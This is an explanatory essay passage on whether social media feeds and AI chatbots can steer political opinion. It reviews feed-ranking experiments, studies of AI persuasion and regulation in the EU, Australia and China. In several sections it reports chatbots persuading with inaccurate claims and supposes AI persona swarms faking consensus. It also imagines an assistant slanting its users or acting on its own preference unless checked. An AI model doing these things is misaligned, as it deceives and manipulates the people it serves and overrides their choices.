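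One of her examples is an experiment on about 61 million American Facebook users on the day of the 2010 congressional elections. Almost all of them saw a message that encouraged them to vote and showed friends who said they had voted. The researchers estimated that the message produced about 340,000 extra votes. That could decide several close races, but it is only about one vote for every 180 people.

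The writer Cory Doctorow replies in *How to Destroy Surveillance Capitalism* (2020) that Zuboff believes too much of what the companies tell their customers. Firms that sell advertising want advertisers to think the firms can change people's minds. Doctorow thinks these firms mostly find people who were already likely to buy, and that their real power comes from monopoly.

Sales figures alone cannot show how much an advertisement changes behaviour. For example, if a company advertises nappies to 1,000 expectant parents and 300 buy them, the platform can report 300 sales. But if 290 would have bought them anyway, the advertisement changed what only 10 people did. A randomised comparison can measure that effect, and the experiments on feeds and chatbots use this method.

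### Switching the algorithm off, and on

During the 2020 American election, academics worked with Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, to change the feeds of consenting users. In one experiment, they replaced the ranked feed with a chronological one, which shows the newest posts first. People used the platforms less and saw different political content, but the researchers detected no change in their political attitudes or polarisation. Other experiments in the project reduced the number of reshared posts, showed fewer posts from like-minded sources or removed political advertisements. These did not measurably change political attitudes either.

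That seems to support Doctorow. But in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) point out that switching an algorithm off shows its full effect only if that effect ends when the algorithm does. So they also tested what happens when people switch one on.

In the summer of 2023, researchers paid American users of X, formerly Twitter, to use either its algorithmic feed or its chronological one, assigned at random, for about seven weeks. In total, 4,965 people finished the study. Before it began, 24% had been using the chronological feed. The table compares those in this group who stayed on it with those who switched to the algorithmic feed.

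| Outcome | Stayed on the chronological feed | Switched to the algorithmic feed |
|---|---|---|
| Used X at least as much as before | 77% | 82% |
| Thought the criminal investigations into Donald Trump were unacceptable | 20% | 25% |
| Had a negative view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky | 33% | 41% |
| Followed at least one conservative account | 8% | 12% |

Switching off the algorithmic feed had no significant effect on any of these outcomes among people who had started on it. Neither switch changed which party people supported or how much they disliked the other party.

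The results probably differ because the algorithm changed whom people followed. It showed them more conservative posts, more political activists and 58% fewer posts from news organisations. Some users then followed conservative activists, whose posts kept appearing after the algorithm was turned off. Leaving a platform removes those posts too, and in a 2018 experiment people who deactivated Facebook became less polarised.

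The study covers one platform under one owner, and the changes came mainly from Republicans and independents. People who had chosen the chronological feed may differ from other users in ways the researchers could not measure, which might explain part of the difference between switching the algorithm on and switching it off. Most participants reported their own compliance with the assigned feed, and the researchers did not measure how participants voted.

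Still, the experiment supports part of Zuboff's claim, because a feed that kept people on the platform also changed some of their opinions. The experiment does not show that X intended the change or sold it to anyone.

### Changing what the algorithm promotes

Outsiders can also rerank a feed without the company's help. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment that did this with a browser extension during the 2024 presidential campaign. A language model checked each political post in a participant's X feed for eight signs of hostility to democracy or to the other party, such as support for political violence. Posts with at least four signs counted as hostile, and made up about 11% of the average feed.

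The study ran for ten days, with feeds left unchanged for the first three, and 1,256 people completed it. For some, the extension pushed hostile posts far down the feed, which cut their exposure by 91%. On a "feeling thermometer" from 0 to 100, they were 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party than a control group. Others saw more hostile posts and became 2.5 degrees colder. Hostile posts also made people angrier and sadder while they were scrolling, but this effect was gone by the final survey.

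About three quarters of participants said they had noticed no effect on their experience of X. Ranking can apparently shift people's feelings about opponents slightly without their realising it, which is what worries its critics.

It is uncertain whether less hostile feeds change how much time people spend on X. An earlier draft of the study, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), reported no significant difference. The Decoder's article on the published version, *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility*, reports that people with less hostile feeds spent slightly less time on X and gave fewer likes. The study was short, and participants were asked to use X only in a web browser.

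*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports a longer test. From September 2024 to February 2025, the researchers' extension gave 9,386 people on X, Facebook and Reddit either their normal feeds or one of five alternatives. One alternative promoted compassionate or well-reasoned posts and demoted insults, and another added news from sources across the political spectrum.

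On average, the alternatives narrowed the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other by 1.5 degrees. American polarisation has been rising by about 0.6 degrees a year, so this reverses roughly two and a half years of that rise. The researchers found no effect on well-being, knowledge of the news, empathy for opponents or support for political violence. Users reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms.

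Time spent fell by about 22 seconds a day on Facebook and 12 seconds on Reddit, but rose by 19 seconds on X. The academics' browser extension therefore kept people on X slightly longer than X's own algorithm did. If that algorithm was meant to maximise time spent, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that platforms have perfected the control of behaviour.

The extension worked only on desktop computers, so participants' phones still showed the normal feeds, which probably weakened the effect. If a whole platform changed its ranking, politicians and journalists might also write different posts. Many participants dropped out, and the last survey drew only 3,739 responses, although the researchers found no sign that the dropouts distorted the comparison.

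Changes to feeds can therefore alter opinions and feelings, usually slightly, but none of these experiments shows a company steering people in any direction it chooses.

### What makes a chatbot persuasive

A chatbot can write a new argument in reply to each objection, whereas a feed can only choose among existing posts. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025, later published in *Science*) reports three experiments on how much this helps chatbots persuade people. The experiments covered 19 language models and 707 political issues, with 76,977 participants.

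Extra training for persuasion made models up to 51% more persuasive, and instructions on how to argue made them up to 27% more persuasive. Using a larger model or tailoring arguments to the individual mattered less. This fits poorly with Zuboff's theory that a company's power depends on how much it knows about each person. The most effective technique seems to have been giving people a lot of information, which requires no personal data.

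The researchers also checked 466,769 of the models' factual claims. The methods that made the models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. A month after talking to one of the models, people retained roughly 40% of the initial change in their views.

In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (*Nature*, 2025), Lin and colleagues tested chatbots on voters in real elections. In the United States, a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters almost 4 points towards her on a 100-point scale. One arguing for Trump moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points towards him. In Canada and Poland, chatbots moved opposition voters by about 10 points. In all three countries, chatbots supporting right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims. But the pro-Trump chatbot was less persuasive than the pro-Harris one, so inaccurate claims do not by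 themselves make a chatbot persuasive.

### AI against debaters and canvassers

These results do not show whether a chatbot can persuade people better than a skilled person can. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared the two in four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated a UK policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text for about 14 minutes with a person or an AI system that argued for it, and rated it again. They were not told which they were talking to.

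The human persuaders had incentives to try hard, including prizes of up to £1,000. The 56 debaters, four of them world champions, chose the issues and had about eight hours of paid preparation. The figures below are changes in opinion compared with a control group that had chatted about a neutral topic.

| Human persuaders | Change in opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
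| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The researchers then let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written in their place. The AI still led by 4.1 points. Its lead disappeared only when it had to write as briefly and slowly as the debaters did.

The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. At full speed, it made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation, or roughly one every 23 seconds. When the researchers slowed it down, it made about 12. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and people could hardly tell when their partner was making things up.

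This makes it harder to separate honest persuasion from manipulation. Few people can check 37 claims during a chat, so a user's ability to reject bad reasons depends on whether the company and its customer have kept those claims accurate.

The fourth experiment measured behaviour. Participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children after chatting with an AI system or one of 18 canvassers. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised money for this charity for seven years. Compared with a neutral chat, the AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence and the canvassers by about 7 pence.

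The money was real, but the amount was small and people had only just received it. The canvassers, who normally talk to people, had to type, and everyone had volunteered for a paid study. The result is good evidence that AI can outperform professionals in text chats with strangers, but much weaker evidence about a large donation or a vote.

In September 2026, 5 to 10 months after the conversations, the researchers contacted participants again. The AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. People who had talked to the AI about Save the Children no longer gave detectably more when they received another £1.

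### Coordinated AI personas

In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (*Science*, January 2026), Schroeder, Cha and colleagues warn that one operator could run thousands of AI personas, each with its own history and style. The personas could join online communities, learn which messages work and endorse one another's posts, making a fringe opinion appear widely held.

Unlike a persuasive chatbot, this threat relies on people's tendency to follow what others seem to think, so it could work even if no single message were very convincing. The article warns of this threat but does not measure how many people such a campaign would persuade. The components of such a campaign exist, and Hackenburg and colleagues cite reports that campaigns and covert influence operations already use AI to hold conversations with voters. But running many personas does not guarantee that people notice or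 believe them.

### From a laboratory effect to control of a population

A chatbot that persuades people in an experiment has a guaranteed audience and no opponent, and researchers measure its effect minutes later. A campaign has none of these advantages. Suppose a candidate uses a persuasive chatbot in a country of 10 million voters. The numbers in this example are invented, except for the 15% in the fourth step, which is roughly the share of the AI's effect that remained in the September follow-up.

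1. People must be reached. Most ignore messages from strangers, and platforms block many automated accounts. If 5% of voters have a long conversation with the chatbot, that is 500,000 people.
2. It must persuade them. Suppose 10% switch to the candidate, which is 50,000 people.
3. Rivals also persuade. If the other candidate's chatbot wins half of them back, 25,000 are left.
4. Effects fade. If the conversations took place months before the election and 15% of the effect survives, 3,750 are left.
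5. Attitudes may not become acts. If two thirds of these people actually vote for the candidate, the campaign has gained 2,500 votes.

That is 0.025% of the electorate. A campaign that waited until the final week would avoid most of the fading and gain about 16,700 votes, or 0.17%. This could decide a very close election and would be a serious problem, but the candidate would still be far from controlling the population.

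### When the same assistant is always there

The calculation assumes that a campaign has to find people and hold their attention, but an assistant that people consult every day already has their attention. Suppose 60% of the same 10 million voters use one company's assistant, and it favours a candidate. If 10% of those 6 million users switch to that candidate, 600,000 people have changed their preference. The effect need not fade, because the assistant can repeat its arguments until polling day, and users may never hear the rival's chatbot. If two thirds of those who switched act on their new preference, the candidate gains 400,000 votes, or 4% of the electorate.

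Competition between persuaders also helps less if they all depend on the same supplier. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that developers can decide which positions their models argue for. An assistant that books, buys and fills in forms for its user may not need to persuade anyone, because it can act on its own preference unless the user checks.

Nobody has shown that repeated conversations with a chatbot build up into control over people's opinions. They might maintain or increase an initial change in opinion, but people might also get used to the chatbot's arguments and discount them. The closest evidence comes from feeds, which people look at daily. Seven weeks of X's algorithm changed some opinions but not party loyalty, and six months of friendlier feeds had only a small effect. Constant exposure therefore does not automatically lead to control.

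Feeds are an imperfect comparison for assistants, though, because a feed contains many authors who contradict one another, whereas an assistant is a single source that can answer a user's doubts. A persistent slant might also be hard for outsiders to find if each user sees only their own conversations. An experiment would have to follow people for months while they used assistants with different slants, and should measure their behaviour as well as their beliefs.

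### Opt-outs and labels

A simple response is to let people turn ranking off. The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to offer a feed not based on profiling. X gave its users a choice in 2023, but 76% of those in the study by Gauthier and colleagues used the algorithmic feed, which was the default. Turning it off for seven weeks did not change the views of those who had been using it. An opt-out probably protects people best if they use it from the start, before the algorithm has influenced whom they follow.

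Better alternatives might attract more people. Stanford University's *Social media research tool lowers the political temperature* (2025) suggests that reranking tools like the one Piccardi and colleagues used could give people more control over their feeds. Northwestern University's *Engagement-based algorithms amplify outrage and toxic political content* (2026) describes a test on Bluesky, a rival to X. Both a chronological feed and one that drew on a more varied mix of posts showed people less contentious content without making their experience worse. A company could make such a feed the default, so users would not have to do anything to get it.

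Disclosure has worked less well with chatbots. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive. This seems to conflict with the idea that hidden influence weakens once people know about it, but an AI label discloses less than the sign in Yeung's cafeteria, which explained why the fruit was in front of the cake. The label doesn't identify who is paying for the message or what they want. A label that named the sponsor and the purpose might work better. The EU's ban on manipulation does not depend on labels, but regulators would usually struggle to prove that a chat caused significant harm.

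### Australia's age limit

Australia has gone further by requiring certain social media platforms, since 10 December 2025, to take reasonable steps to stop people under 16 from holding accounts. Companies had removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts by mid-December and blocked at least 300,000 more by March, according to Digital Watch's *Australia reviews compliance with under-16 social media age ban*.

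The effect on children has been smaller than one would expect from these numbers. *Early days, early insights* (2026), a report by Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, compares surveys from just before the law took effect with surveys from three months afterwards.

| Share of under-16s who | Before the law | Three months later |
|---|---|---|
| Had a social media account | 52.4% | 42.1% |
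| Used social media, with or without an account | 85.9% | 81.5% |
| Felt they were missing out by not having social media | 43.3% | 36.3% |

The share of children with an account fell by about a fifth. Most children who had accounts before the law kept them or made new ones, mainly because the platforms did not check ages effectively. Removing 4.7 million accounts could have had only a modest effect if many were unused or belonged to children with several. Some children may also have stopped admitting they have an account, which would make the law look more effective than it is.

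In March, eSafety's *Five social media platforms flagged for compliance issues* raised concerns about Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube. To win a penalty in court, the regulator must show that a company failed to take reasonable steps, which depends on what the company could have done and at what cost. Having many underage users does not prove that a company broke the law.

The law counts as resistance, because a legislature has limited the companies' access to children. So far, it has reduced the number of accounts more than the use of social media. Children who watch without an account give a platform less information about themselves, but ranking can still influence what they see. A smaller share of children now feel they are missing out, which may matter more in the long run, because it is easier to stay off a platform when friends do too. The regulator plans to follow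 more than 4,000 children and families for two years and says it is too early to judge whether the law has achieved its aims.

Better enforcement in Australia might reduce the influence of feeds on children, but it might also make everyone easier to identify. A platform cannot reliably exclude 15-year-olds without checking the ages of older users too, which could mean collecting identity documents or scanning faces.

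### China's rules on human-like AI

China's rules cover AI systems that imitate people, such as companions and digital partners. IAPP's *China's new AI rules* links the rules to concerns about emotional dependence, manipulation and psychological harm, especially among minors and older people. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, published them in April 2026 with four other bodies, including the police ministry, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins. The rules took effect on 15 July.

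Some of China's rules on AI companions clearly help users. Article 19 requires providers to offer a convenient way to leave the service, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Interim Measures for the Administration of Humanized Interactive Services of Artificial Intelligence*. This matters because a company earns more from a companion that makes leaving difficult. Duball reports in *China's regulation on AI companions takes force* that the rules also limit how models may behave and hold providers liable for violations.

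The rules changed what companies offer. In July, the *South China Morning Post* reported in *ByteDance and Alibaba to disable humanlike AI custom agents as new rules loom* that both companies were withdrawing the feature. The report does not establish whether users became less dependent, and some may simply have lost a companion they valued.

The rules also serve the state. *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026), an article in the Chinese newspaper Economic Information Daily, lists national security and the public interest among the rules' aims, alongside individual rights. An earlier draft would have banned content that the authorities consider harmful to national interests or the social order, according to Wikipedia's *Interim Measures for the Management of Anthropomorphic AI Interactive Services*. A companion chatbot that had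 to avoid such content could not freely discuss a protest with a user who wanted to.

User identification may matter more than censorship. Digital Policy Alert's *Interim Measures for Administration of Anthropomorphic Artificial Intelligence Interaction Services* classifies Article 12, which covers providers' agreements with users, as a user identification requirement. People tell AI companions things they would not tell an official, and if the provider knows who they are, police could ask it for the conversations. Protecting users from dependence can also require monitoring, because a company would struggle to notice that someone is becoming dependent without studying how they use the service.

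Chinese internet users might object to the state reading their private chats if they thought about it. In Chen and Zhan's experiments, participants supported street cameras but leaned against state analysis of their messages and searches. But a rule that promises to protect children from addictive AI companions is much easier to support than one that openly lets the state read private chats.

The rules therefore both protect users and extend state control. They are likely to protect people from companies, because the regulator can punish a provider that breaks the rules, but they offer little protection from the government, because China's courts do not restrain the ruling party. A right to leave an AI companion is still valuable, but it does not stop officials from obtaining what the user has already told the companion.
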